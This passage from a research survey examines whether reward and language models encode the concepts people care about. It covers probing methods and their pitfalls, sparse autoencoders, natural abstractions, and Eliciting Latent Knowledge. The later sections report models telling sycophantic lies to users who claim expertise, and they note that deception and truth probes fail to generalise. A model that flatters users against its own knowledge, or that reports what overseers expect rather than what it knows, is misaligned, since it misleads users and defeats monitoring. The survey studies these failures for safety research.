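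Lourenço, Bobu and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, add another possible cause of a puzzling correction. The robot may have learned the relevant feature in a way that doesn't carry over to new surroundings. For example, it might have learned to avoid a laptop while a vase stood on it. If someone then moves only the laptop, the robot can't tell whether to avoid the laptop's new position or the vase. A robot that treats every puzzling correction as a sign of a missing feature would keep adding near-copies of features it already has, and each copy could learn a coincidental association. Their method uses corrections near the object to check whether an existing feature relates to it. If one does, the robot adapts that feature to the new layout. If none does, it asks the person for data about a new one. They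 tested the method only on a simulated arm.

### Rich models can explain almost any correction

The robot can also fail to notice that it has misunderstood. In another of the 2020 experiments, people again kept the cup away from their bodies but started from a different position. Some of their paths happened to stay well clear of the laptop, and the robot became highly confident that these people were avoiding it. Other people took paths that ignored the laptop, and the robot correctly concluded that it didn't understand them. When the researchers combined all 12 demonstrations, the robot was less confident than in a case it did understand, but it still slightly favored avoiding the laptop as the explanation.

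A robot that can consider more objectives is more likely to make this mistake. Suppose the robot in the worked example also considers a third objective, perhaps a preference for a certain bend in the path, which happens to give the three trajectories costs of 1, 1 and 0. All three objectives start out equally likely, and the person again picks the trajectory that keeps the coffee away from them. Under the third objective, this choice looks nearly perfect at β = 5. After one choice, the robot gives the third objective a probability of 66%, and the probability of β = 0 falls from 96% to 50%. After a second identical choice, these probabilities are 83% and 25%.

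A neural network can represent so many such objectives that one will fit almost any single correction. In Milli's terms, a richer model makes a robot more obedient, because the robot can find some justification for nearly every order. If that justification is wrong, the robot will do the wrong thing when the situation changes. Repeating the same correction doesn't help, as the example shows. The robot needs corrections in varied situations, such as one in which the path that bends the right way also passes close to the person. With enough variety, any one wrong objective is less likely to fit all the corrections.

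## How to test whether a model encodes a feature

When a robot can't explain a correction, developers with access to its model's internals can check directly whether a feature is missing. They usually use a *probe*, a small classifier that tries to predict the feature from the model's *activations*, which are the numbers its layers compute.

### The procedure

In the notation of Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a model turns an input $x$ into activations $f_l(x)$ at layer $l$. Let $z$ be 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it isn't. A linear probe estimates

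$$P(z = 1 \mid x) = \sigma\big(w^\top f_l(x) + b\big),$$

and training adjusts only $w$ and $b$, while the model stays as it is. Suppose developers want to know whether a reward model for medical advice encodes that a patient is allergic to penicillin.

1. Define the concept. A conversation can mention a penicillin allergy that belongs to the patient's sister.
2. Collect conversations with and without the allergy that are otherwise as alike as possible, and label them.
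3. Run the model on each one and record its activations at a chosen layer and word. The last word is a common choice, because by then the model has processed the whole conversation.
4. Train the probe on some of the conversations.
5. Test it on the rest.
6. Test it on conversations of a different kind, perhaps in French, or with the allergy mentioned much earlier.

A common score is the AUC, the probability that the probe rates a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

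Mistakes in the second step are easy to miss. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, examined a dataset for distinguishing ChatGPT's writing from people's. The ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts in a space. A feature that responded mainly to punctuation distinguished the two with an AUC of 0.82. Held-out texts from the same dataset share the flaw, so the fifth step can't reveal it, but the sixth might.

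### How much of the result comes from the probe

A powerful enough probe can learn a task by itself, as long as the activations identify the input. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this with ELMo, an early language model, and the task of labelling each word's part of speech. Their *control task* gives every word in the vocabulary a random label, which it keeps in every sentence. The labels have no linguistic meaning, so a probe can only memorise them. They define

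$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The largest of these probes is 0.1 points more accurate than the linear one, but it can memorise nearly any labelling, so its 97.3% is weaker evidence about ELMo. Ranking layers by selectivity can reverse their ranking by accuracy. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

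Another control is to probe a copy of the model with random parameters. *Probing via Prompting* (Li, Cotterell and Sachan, 2022) did this with GPT-2. A linear probe identified parts of speech correctly 89.6% of the time on the trained model and 38.8% on the random one. Always guessing the most common label would have scored 12.6%, so even a random network preserves a good deal of information about its input.

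They then ran the control task on both models. The linear probe's accuracy on random labels was 48.8% on the trained model and 35.8% on the untrained one, and a larger probe's was 69.6% and 45.7%, so accuracy on random labels doesn't depend only on the probe. This is probably because training makes words easier to tell apart, which also makes their random labels easier to memorise. Low selectivity can therefore result from a representation that identifies words clearly, as well as from a probe that is too powerful.

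The right probe size depends on what has to use the feature. A linear probe on a standard reward model's final hidden state has the same power as the linear layer that computes the reward. If only a larger probe succeeds, the hidden state contains the information, but the reward layer can't use it until training changes the encoder. Comparing the model with an untrained one matters less here. The comparison shows whether training produced the feature, but the reward layer can use a feature even if a random network would also have preserved it.

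### Encoded but not used

A successful probe doesn't show that the model relies on what the probe found. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using two datasets of equal size. One had only past-tense sentences, so tense couldn't help with the task, and the other had sentences in mixed tenses. They then probed both sets of networks for tense, using new sentences in the past and present. For one type of network, the probe was right 82.8% of the time after past-tense training and 82.9% after mixed training, compared with 50% for guessing.

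Much of this information came from the ready-made word vectors the networks started with. When the networks learned word vectors from scratch, the figures fell to 63.1% and 63.8%, still above chance. In another test, the researchers scattered a letter at random through strings where it had no bearing on the answer, and a probe still detected it with accuracy well above chance.

Finding out whether a model uses a feature requires changing the feature and observing what the model does. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this with BERT, a language model that predicts words in a text. They trained a linear probe to predict a property from the activations, then removed the directions the probe relied on. They repeated both steps on what was left until no linear probe could predict the property better than guessing the most common label. They then measured how well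 BERT could still predict words.

This needs two controls, because removing anything from the activations might do damage. The first is to remove the same number of random directions. The second is to give the property back as an explicit input and retrain the last step, to check whether losing this property caused the damage.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Word prediction before | After removal | After random removal | With the property given back |
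|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (45 types) | 89.5% | 94.1% | 12.3% | 56.5% | 92.7% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% | 73.8% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% | 97.0% |

BERT clearly uses parts of speech, since removing that information hurt its word predictions far more than random removal did, and restoring it repaired nearly all the damage. Elazar and colleagues conclude that BERT also uses grammatical relations, but the evidence is weaker. Removing those relations meant removing 738 of 768 dimensions, and removing that many at random did almost as much harm. A probe could easily detect where phrases start, yet BERT predicted words just as well without this information. The test covers only what happens after the point of removal, so BERT may already have used the information in earlier layers.

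Developers can also strengthen a feature instead of removing it. In work Belinkov describes, Giulianelli and colleagues adjusted a language model's activations to make a probe for singular and plural more accurate. The model then did better on sentences that test subject-verb agreement, so it was using the information the probe had found.

How well a probe can read a feature from a model's activations may not show how much the model uses that feature. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. In the final layer, a probe could read the count from the activations at the objects' positions, but those activations had no influence on the answer. In the middle layers, the activations at the same positions did influence the answer, though a probe could barely read the count from them. Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*,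 report a similar gap for a truthfulness probe. Removing features that both the probe and the model relied on flipped up to 27% of outputs, compared with 6% for features that only the probe relied on.

### Why a failed probe proves little

The counting result also shows that researchers can put a probe in the wrong place. A plausible explanation is that each object's position holds information only about that object, and the model adds this information up elsewhere. In the same models, a probe on a separate summary position predicted the count with about 90% accuracy by the middle layers.

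The feature may also be there in a form that a linear probe can't read. Suppose a reward model encodes which of two drugs an answer recommends, $u = \pm 1$, and which of the two the patient is allergic to, $v = \pm 1$. The answer is dangerous when they match. A linear function $r(u,v) = w_1 u + w_2 v + c$ always satisfies

$$r(1,1) + r(-1,-1) = 2c = r(1,-1) + r(-1,1),$$

so it can't be lower for both dangerous cases than for both safe ones. If all four cases are equally common, a linear probe trained to detect a match gives each one a probability of 50%. A probe with a hidden layer could solve the problem. The linear layer that computes the reward fails just as the linear probe does, so in this case the failed probe is a correct warning about the reward, even though the model encodes both facts. The "scratched" input that Tien and colleagues added to their robot's reward model filled a similar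 gap.

Wrong labels can also make a good probe look inaccurate. Kantamneni and colleagues studied a well-known dataset of sentences labeled grammatical or ungrammatical. When their probes classified a sentence labeled grammatical as ungrammatical, the probes were usually right. The majority vote of three large language models differed from 25% of the labels in a sample of 1,000.

### Comparing matched pairs

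The aliasing proof in the first section suggests a more direct test. It starts with a conversation $x_i$ in which the patient is allergic to penicillin, and uses two variants of it. The first, $x_i^c$, changes only the concept, for instance by replacing the penicillin allergy with a pollen allergy. The second, $x_i^n$, changes something irrelevant by a similar amount, such as the patient's home town. A language model can help write the variants. *MemHarness* (2026), a paper on memory in AI agents, gives a prompt for changing one fact while keeping the style, names and length the same.

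Then record how far each change moves the representation:

$$\Delta_i^c = \phi_R(x_i^c) - \phi_R(x_i), \qquad \Delta_i^n = \phi_R(x_i^n) - \phi_R(x_i).$$

If $\Delta_i^c$ is exactly zero, the representation merges the two conversations and the proof applies to them. This result is firmer than a failed probe because it doesn't depend on training a classifier, but it applies only to the pair tested. Hand-written features often produce exact zeros, but neural networks seldom do unless the passage that differs is truncated from their input.

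When the difference is small but not zero, its size is a poor guide to how well the model encodes the feature. Suppose the representation has 1,000 dimensions. Changing the allergy always moves it by 2 in the same direction, while changing the home town moves it by 10 in a random direction. The home town moves the representation five times as far, but a random movement of 10 has a typical component of only $10/\sqrt{1000} \approx 0.3$ along any one direction. Along the allergy's direction, the allergy's effect is therefore about six times as large as the home town's.

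A better test is to compute the average direction $d$ of the concept changes from half the pairs, then compare $d^\top \Delta_i^c$ with $d^\top \Delta_i^n$ on the other half. If the first is consistently large and positive while the second scatters around zero, the representation encodes the concept, at least for conversations like these. If the two are similar, the model may lack the concept or encode it differently in different contexts.

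Developers can use the same pairs to test the reward by adding an answer that recommends penicillin to each conversation and comparing the scores. If the representation separates the two conversations in each pair but the scores don't differ, the reward doesn't depend on the allergy. If the score changes with the home town, the reward depends on a nuisance variable.

### Where a vision-language model loses information

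Probes at successive stages can show where a feature disappears. In *Response Wide Shut?*, Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025) studied models in which a visual encoder processes an image, a projection converts the result for a language model, and the language model produces the answer. They trained linear probes on the output of each stage and also scored the models' written answers. The method needs access to the activations, so the models are open; all date from before 2025. The table shows results for the smaller version of one of these models, LLaVA-1.5.

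| Task | Visual encoder | Projection | Language model's output | Written answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects | 98.0% | 97.5% | 92.8% | 93.6% |
| Dog breeds and bird species | 92.1% | 88.0% | 30.0% | 27.3% |
| Counting one to four objects | 93.0% | 94.0% | 81.0% | 81.0% |
| Above, below, left or right | 50.2% | 51.0% | 61.0% | 63.0% |

To check the probes, the researchers also trained them on shuffled labels. To check that the models weren't guessing from the wording of the questions, they gave a language model the questions without the images. It scored 25.6% on spatial relations, where chance is 25%, and no more than 11.6% on breeds and species, where chance is about 7%.

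For breeds and species, the encoder and projection preserve the information, but the language model doesn't express it in its answers, so a better encoder would help little. Chandhok and colleagues attribute the problem to the training that connects the encoder to the language model, because only 0.17% of its examples concerned dog breeds. A larger language model helped somewhat. In LLaVA-NeXT, a later model, increasing the language model's size from 7 billion to 34 billion parameters raised the accuracy of written answers about dog breeds from 31.0% to 49.4%, while a probe on the encoder stayed at about 91%. The information may also survive in the language model's middle layers, as the correct count often did in the study by Zhou and colleagues, but Chandhok and colleagues didn't probe those layers.

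For spatial relations, Chandhok and colleagues agree with *Eyes Wide Shut?* that the encoder is at fault. But their figures suggest that the probe missed some information. The larger version of LLaVA-1.5 answered 74.0% of the spatial questions correctly, while a probe on its encoder scored only 50.5%. The language model receives the image only through the encoder, so the encoder's output must have contained enough information for 74%. The probe received an average over all positions in the image, which may have discarded much of the information about where things were. The encoder may still be weak at spatial relations, but the probe's low score doesn't show that the encoder's output lacks the information the probe missed.

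The study also altered photographs to see what the probes relied on. A probe on LLaVA-NeXT's encoder identified the main object in 77.5% of ordinary photographs. When a silhouette replaced the object, accuracy fell to 63.7% with the original background and 47.9% with a white one. The probe therefore identified objects partly from their usual surroundings.

### Predicting activations from features

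The scores of two probes are hard to compare. In a speech model, one probe might identify the speaker 95% of the time and another the speech sound 70%, but the tasks differ in difficulty, so this doesn't show which feature shapes the activations more. In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) reverse the procedure with an *encoding probe*, which predicts the activations from a list of known features. They then leave out one set of features at a time and measure how much more of the variance in the activations goes unexplained.

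Researchers applied the method to a speech model fine-tuned to recognise speakers. In its top layers, an ordinary probe could still identify speech sounds better than chance. But leaving out the phonetic features hardly changed the unexplained variance, while leaving out the speaker's identity raised it almost to 1. The method also handles correlated features. A probe for grammar might succeed only because it detects words, but in BERT, leaving out grammatical features made the prediction worse even when information about the words stayed in.

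As Shen and colleagues point out, the encoding probe doesn't show what a model uses either, and their version detects only linear relationships. A feature can also explain very little of the representation's variance and still determine the output, because a later layer can give it a large weight. In the matched-pair example, the allergy changed the representation much less than the home town did, but a linear reward could easily pick it out.

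### Sparse autoencoders as probes

All these methods require developers to name the concept first, which is awkward if the missing feature is one that nobody thought of. A *sparse autoencoder* looks for features without labels. It approximates each activation vector $h$ as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list,

$$h \approx \sum_j z_j d_j,$$

where most of the numbers $z_j$, called *latents*, are zero for any given input. Ideally each latent stands for one concept that a person could recognise.

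Kantamneni and colleagues compared probes built on up to 128 latents with ordinary methods applied to the raw activations, using 113 yes-or-no datasets. When each probe used only the last word's activations, the latent-based probes did better on 2.2% of datasets. They didn't help on average when data were scarce, unbalanced or badly labelled, and they often did worse when the test data differed in kind from the training data. One latent detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99, which fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the sentences into French. The latent didn't respond to the French phrase.

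A weak baseline can make latents look more useful than they are. Latents that drew on every word of the text beat ordinary probes on 19.6% of datasets when the probes used only the last word, but on only 8.7% when the probes could also use every word.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) gives further reasons for caution. It tested four leading autoencoder designs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, some common and some rare. Three designs recovered only 7–9% of the features and the fourth recovered 43%, although all four explained about 71% of the variance. They recovered mostly common features, so an autoencoder is especially likely to miss a rare but important one, such as a drug allergy. On a real language model, autoencoders with key parts held at or near random values scored 0.69 on a probing test, against 0.72 for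 fully trained ones.

Measuring progress is also difficult. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) found that a test based on the 113 datasets was the most reliable of those examined, but even it was poor at distinguishing variants of one design. Scores on two other popular measures could get worse as an autoencoder trained, and Chanin advises against both.

A model can encode a concept that is missing from the latents. In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026), a linear probe predicted errors in a particle's estimated direction with an AUC of 0.925, but no single latent passed the paper's checks for the same task. Latents can still be useful for finding things to test. Kantamneni and his co-authors first found the full stops and the bad grammar labels by using latents, although ordinary probes could have found both.

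### What each pattern of results shows

No single test answers every question about a feature, so the conclusion depends on the combination of results.

| Result | Conclusion it permits |
|---|---|
| Changing only the concept leaves the representation exactly the same | The representation merges these cases, and feedback can't separate them unless the encoder or its input changes |
| Probes of several kinds fail at every layer, with checked labels, and matched pairs show no consistent difference | The feature is probably absent or very faint, but this isn't proof |
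| A linear probe fails on the final hidden state, but a larger probe succeeds and also passes its controls | The information is present, but a linear reward can't use it in this form |
| A probe succeeds at one stage and fails at the next | The feature is lost or becomes harder to read between the two |
| A probe succeeds on held-out data but fails on data of a different kind | The probe found a correlate, or the model encodes a narrower concept |
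| A probe does equally well on an untrained copy of the model | The feature is available, but there is no evidence that training produced it |
| A probe succeeds, but removing the feature does no more harm than removing random directions | The feature is encoded, with no evidence that later layers use it |
| Removing the feature does much more harm than random removal, and giving it back repairs the damage | The model uses the feature, or something very closely tied to it |
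| Matched pairs differ consistently in the representation but get the same reward | The reward ignores a feature that it could use, so feedback on such pairs should help |
| No sparse autoencoder latent matches the concept | Nothing about whether the model encodes it |

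## Whether capable models come to encode what people care about

Many of the systems in earlier sections were small. One robot represented heights, laptops and little else, and the network that never learned to recognise a successful scratch was tiny by current standards. Laptops, hot coffee and penicillin allergies appear many times in a large language model's training data, so capability alone might be enough for a model to represent the missing features.

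Even a capable model can't distinguish two situations that give it exactly the same observations, although it may make more of small clues. If its observations do carry information about a feature people care about, researchers still need to establish separately whether the model *encodes* the concept, so that a probe can find it, whether its version of the concept *matches* people's, even in cases unlike any that people have labelled, and whether its behaviour *depends* on the concept. For example, a model could accurately encode "dangerous for this patient" and still recommend the dangerous drug.

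### Concepts that any good learner would find

According to the alignment researcher John Wentworth's *natural abstraction hypothesis*, the structure of the world makes some concepts more useful than others, so very different learners will arrive at the same ones. A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, but you need only a few numbers, such as its temperature and pressure, to predict whether it will burst a balloon. Similarly, the parts of a laptop move together, so tracking the laptop as one object takes less computation than tracking hundreds of parts.

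*Evaluate the extent to which large language models have natural abstractions*, a call for research on the hypothesis, spells out what would follow if it were true. Large networks, and language models in particular, would learn faithful models of human values, and developers could sidestep much of the alignment problem. Getting to that conclusion takes four steps:

1. Most details of a system have no effect on anything far away, and a short summary captures the ones that do.
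2. Learners of many kinds find the same summaries, because the summaries save memory and computation.
3. People's everyday concepts are summaries of this sort.
4. What people value depends on those concepts.

Some evidence supports the second step. For example, networks trained on different chemical datasets end up with similar representations of small molecules. But networks can have similar representations that still differ from people's.

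The classic evidence for the third step comes from AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath and colleagues (2022) trained linear probes on AlphaZero's activations to predict concepts that programmers had written into a conventional chess engine, such as material advantage and king safety. The probes could predict many of these concepts, so AlphaZero must have learned them through self-play.

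However, those concepts all help a player win. People came up with king safety because an exposed king tends to lose, and AlphaZero was also trained to win. Its training did not reward learning whether the opponent enjoyed the game. People care about some features that help with a model's training task and some that don't. Whether a cup is full affects what happens next, so a robot that predicts its surroundings well will probably track it. Whether a joke humiliated someone may hardly change a robot's camera images, but it changes a great deal of what people write afterwards. The hypothesis is therefore more plausible for models trained on human writing than for models trained on video.

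Summaries also leave out whatever rarely matters. A penicillin allergy makes no difference to most conversations, so a model could predict text very well on average while tracking allergies badly.

### What an agent must know to reach its goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent which can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned how its environment behaves. It also proves that an outsider can recover this knowledge just by watching which actions the agent chooses.

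The proof works by giving the agent a series of either-or goals. Suppose we want to know what a robot has learned about the chance of spilling a cup when it tilts it. We ask it to tilt 100 cups, but first to choose its goal by pressing one of two buttons. With the left button, it succeeds if there are at most $k$ spills, and with the right, if there are more than $k$. A competent robot presses whichever button makes success more likely. If it presses the right button when $k$ is 5, the left when $k$ is 50, and switches at around $k$ = 20, its behaviour reveals that it estimates the chance of a spill at about 20%.

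Let $P$ be the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, and $\hat P$ the estimate that we recover. Let $n$ be the number of sub-goals that the agent can handle in sequence, and let its chance of success always be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible. Then

$$|\hat P - P| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

With $P$ = 0.2, $n$ = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.06. Agents that perform better or can handle longer goals must have more accurate models. Richens and his co-authors also tested a simplified version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but the procedure still recovered the probabilities with a low average error.

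The bound is much weaker for rare events. If a spill has a probability of 0.001 and the other numbers stay the same, the error can be as large as 0.0047, nearly five times the probability. The agent would have to handle about 2,200 sub-goals in sequence before the bound fell to the size of the probability. Richens and colleagues accept that agents need not learn low-probability transitions. Some of the things people care about most, such as severe allergic reactions, are rare events.

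It also matters which goals the agent can achieve. To recover the chance of a spill, the proof uses goals that mention spills. An agent that is competent at those goals must know about spills, but the proof doesn't show that it needs this knowledge to achieve other goals. The paper defines a general agent as one that can pursue every goal that combines states and actions of the environment, so the assumption already covers goals about spills. A second theorem shows that if an agent cares only about the immediate result of its next action, its choices need not reveal anything about the transition probabilities. A reward model that scores one answer at a time isn't pursuing multi-step goals either, so the main theorem doesn't apply to it.

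The original proof requires the agent to observe the full state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes this requirement and also allows the agent to act at random, as long as δ is below one half. The extended theorem holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals still refer to the true states. An agent can achieve such a goal without finding out, but it has to know the odds of achieving each of two goals to pick the better one at the start.

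Cifuentes points out that the result changes if the goals refer to observations instead. An agent that sees the same thing in every state can then be optimal without knowing anything about the world. Goals about observations are closer to how developers train many agents. If a cleaning robot earns its reward whenever a camera shows a tidy floor, it does not need to represent what is under the rug. It will learn about a mess there only if the mess eventually affects something the camera can see.

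Finally, the theorem shows that the agent's policy contains a model of the world. It does not show that the agent plans with this model, or that the model takes a form that a linear reward could use.

### Good predictions from a poor model of the world

The first reason for doubt is that networks can predict extremely well without learning what lies behind their predictions. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, on ten million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' next positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999.

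They then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on each planet, which depends only on the masses and the distance between the planet and its sun. A network that had learned Newton's laws should have done this well, but its predictions were poor. The researchers used a program that searches for formulas to find the law of gravity that the predictions followed. It found a different formula for each of five groups of solar systems, and some of the formulas didn't include distance. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered the correct law every time.

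The same paper introduces a general test of what a network has learned and applies it to the board game Othello. The researchers gave every possible board a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tuned the network on a small sample of games with these labels. They repeated this many times with new random labels, each time examining the network's predictions for games outside the sample. If the network represents games by their boards, two games that lead to the same board should get the same prediction, and two games that lead to different boards should not consistently get matching predictions across the repetitions.

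A transformer trained to predict Othello moves scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. A transformer without that training scored 0.71 and 0.84, so training on games made the network more likely to merge different boards. It tended to merge boards that allow the same next moves, and naming a legal move doesn't require telling those boards apart.

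This resembles the aliasing in the first section, but it arises from the training objective. It is also milder, because earlier studies had found that probes could read the Othello board from a network's activations. A network can apparently encode the board and still not use it when learning something new from a few examples. Reward learning usually fine-tunes a pretrained network on a limited number of human judgements, so the reward could depend on a coarser concept than the one evaluators had in mind, even if a probe finds both in the network. Vafa and colleagues also found that networks that scored better on their test were better at learning new board-related tasks, such as judging which player has more pieces.

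The failure with the planets was partly due to how the coordinates were encoded. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) examined the same network and found that it represented space poorly. The network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols, with nothing to indicate that symbol 3,000 lies next to symbol 3,001. In their own smaller version of the task, Liu and colleagues supplied coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training so that errors wouldn't build up. They then varied how many past positions the network received and used linear probes to look for two kinds of quantity.

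| Past positions visible | Gravitational force (R²) | Shape of the orbit (R²) | Long-range predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 | Less accurate |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 | More accurate |

With two positions, the network calculated forces, as Newton did. With 100, it fitted an ellipse to the orbit and continued the curve, as Kepler did.

This result gives each side some support. Ellipses and forces are both human concepts, and the network learned each of them without help, as the natural abstraction hypothesis predicts. But a design choice determined which one it learned, and the version that predicted better represented force less precisely. If people's preferences had depended on force, the better predictor would have had the worse representation of what they cared about. Liu and colleagues suspect that only the Newtonian network would cope with situations far outside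 its training data, but they didn't test this.

These networks were small and trained on a single kind of data, so we can infer little from them about what a model trained on physics textbooks represents. But they show that accurate prediction alone isn't evidence that a model represents any particular concept.

### Values that refer to a person's own picture of the world

Wentworth, who developed the natural abstraction hypothesis, also gave one of the main reasons to think it might not be enough. *The Pointers Problem* opens with an AI that shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. In one world, a genocide is quietly happening in a distant country, but the person doesn't notice it in the pictures and ranks that world about as high as one without a genocide. A summary by another writer, *the pointers problem distilled*, says that an AI that relies only on such rankings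 will optimise people's estimates of their values instead of the values themselves.

So far this is the problem of partial views that Lang and colleagues analysed. But Wentworth argues that people's values mostly concern *latent variables*, which a person infers and never observes directly, such as whether a friend is happy. These variables belong to the person's model of the world. To act on them, an AI has to find their counterparts in its own model, and there may be none. The person may also never have worked out a variable's value, or the evidence may not determine it.

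Suppose a physician in 1700 could ask a modern medical AI to balance a patient's humours, the four bodily fluids that physicians of the time used to explain illness. One of them, black bile, doesn't exist. The AI's model of the body is far more accurate than the physician's and contains nothing that stands for black bile, so in this case greater capability has made the mismatch worse.

To predict what a physician in 1700 would write, a language model has to represent what the physician believed, including beliefs about black bile and the other humours. It would then encode the humours as part of its model of physicians rather than its model of bodies. This is probably the best reason to expect that large language models encode most human concepts, including mistaken ones.

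Even if the natural abstraction hypothesis is true, it solves only part of the problem, because a model can contain a concept without anyone having a way to pick it out. The hypothesis also leaves open which variable the reward should depend on. Suppose a physician who believes in humours wants an AI to balance a patient's humours. If the reward depends on what the physician believes, the AI can earn it by announcing that the humours are in balance. If it depends on something in the patient's body, someone has to decide what the physician really wanted, which was presumably a healthy patient.

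### The reporter and the diamond

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report by Christiano, Cotra and Xu, presents the difficulty of picking out a concept as a training problem. In its example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the vault's camera will show. A thief could take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The AI might correctly predict the unchanged image because it has worked out what the thief did. To get at this knowledge, the developers train a second network, the *reporter*, to read the AI's activations and answer the question "Is the diamond still there?" They supply the answers for the training examples themselves.

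At least two kinds of reporter would do well in training. A *direct translator* looks up what the AI knows about the diamond. A *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the camera image. Suppose the developers label 1,000 scenes and get every one right. Both reporters agree with all 1,000 labels, so nothing in the data favours the translator. If the developers instead mislabel ten scenes because the camera image is misleading, the simulator still agrees with all 1,000 labels, but the translator agrees with only 990. Training then favours the simulator, and more data of the same kind would strengthen that preference.

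Developers could try to make the reporter translate what the AI knows, rather than simulate a person's answers, by preferring simple reporters. This works if the AI has a single clean variable for the diamond, because the translation is then simple. Christiano, Cotra and Xu worry about an *ontology mismatch*, in which the AI describes the vault in terms that have no simple equivalent of "diamond". Translation would then be complicated, and simulating a person might be simpler. *Evaluate the extent to which large language models have natural abstractions* connects this worry to the debate over natural abstractions: if networks do converge on human-like concepts, that limits how hard the translation can be, and the worst case wouldn't occur in practice.

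A linear probe is about as simple as a reporter can be, so experiments with probes can test how well simple reporters work. The most informative cases are those where people's beliefs differ from the facts.

### Probes for truth

Most of this research concerns truth, partly because researchers can look up the right answers. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) compiled true and false statements of five kinds: definitions, facts about the world, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds, and ethical statements such as "I told the jury the correct information". They collected about 1,200 of each of the first four kinds and 4,000 ethical statements. They then trained linear probes on the activations of Llama-3.3-70B, an open language model.

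Each probe reached an AUC above 0.95 on new statements of the kind it was trained on, and also worked well on the other four kinds. For example, a probe trained on definitions, including geometric ones, could tell decent behaviour from bad behaviour. This is good evidence that the model encodes something general that separates what is true or acceptable from what is false or unacceptable.

The researchers then tested the probes on *sycophantic* lies, in which a model tells users what they already believe. They first asked the model science and mathematics questions to get its own answers. They then asked again, adding an introduction in which a user claimed expertise, such as a doctorate in mathematics, and stated an answer. They recorded a lie whenever the model switched to the user's answer, and paired each lie with a case that had the same question and introduction but where the model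 kept its own answer. The probes trained on ordinary statements scored only about 0.55 on these pairs, barely better than guessing.

In a further test to separate truth from expectation, the researchers told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so the user expected false statements and a true statement counted as a lie. Under this labelling, a probe that tracked only the facts would score close to 0, and one that tracked only the user's expectations would score close to 1. The probes again scored around 0.55, so they tracked neither. It is debatable whether a true statement counts as a lie in this game, so the sycophancy result is the more worrying of the two.

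When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the data together, it did well on everything. The model's activations therefore contain a general direction for truth that the narrower probes had not captured. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports similar failures but concludes that the different versions of truth are irreconcilable. Its probes for different tasks had little in common, and a mixture of several probes didn't generalise reliably either. The joint probe is evidence against that conclusion, at least for the model that Ying and colleagues studied.

 

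Joint training is limited in practice because it needs labelled examples from every domain, including sycophantic lies, and no labels exist for kinds of dishonesty that nobody has thought of yet.

Probes sometimes transfer well to a different kind of data. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) trained probes on simple factual statements and tested them on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. For a model with 8 billion parameters, these probes generally beat probes trained on MMLU questions. Training a probe on clean examples of a concept may work better than training it on examples from the task where it will be used.

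A failed probe can also mislead, because the model may still encode the feature. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes truth probes that fail even though the truth is still linearly readable from the activations. This can happen when truth and some other target match throughout the training data, so the remedy is to test on cases where they differ, as the diamond puzzle also suggests.

Further training can make a model represent examples of the same concept less similarly. Ying and colleagues compared chat models with the base models they were made from. Probes trained on the non-ethical statements detected sycophantic lies with an AUC of 0.74 in the base versions of two Llama models. In the chat versions, the AUC fell to 0.62 for the 70-billion-parameter model and 0.59 for the 8-billion-parameter model. The training that turns a base model into an assistant had moved sycophantic lies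 further from other falsehoods in the models' representations. This may help to explain why chat models are more sycophantic, although the comparison doesn't show which change caused the other.

### Probes for deception

Deception probes show the same gap between familiar and unfamiliar data. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), three of five probes reached a perfect AUC of 1.000 on data like their training data. On two unfamiliar datasets combined, the best of the five scored 0.722.

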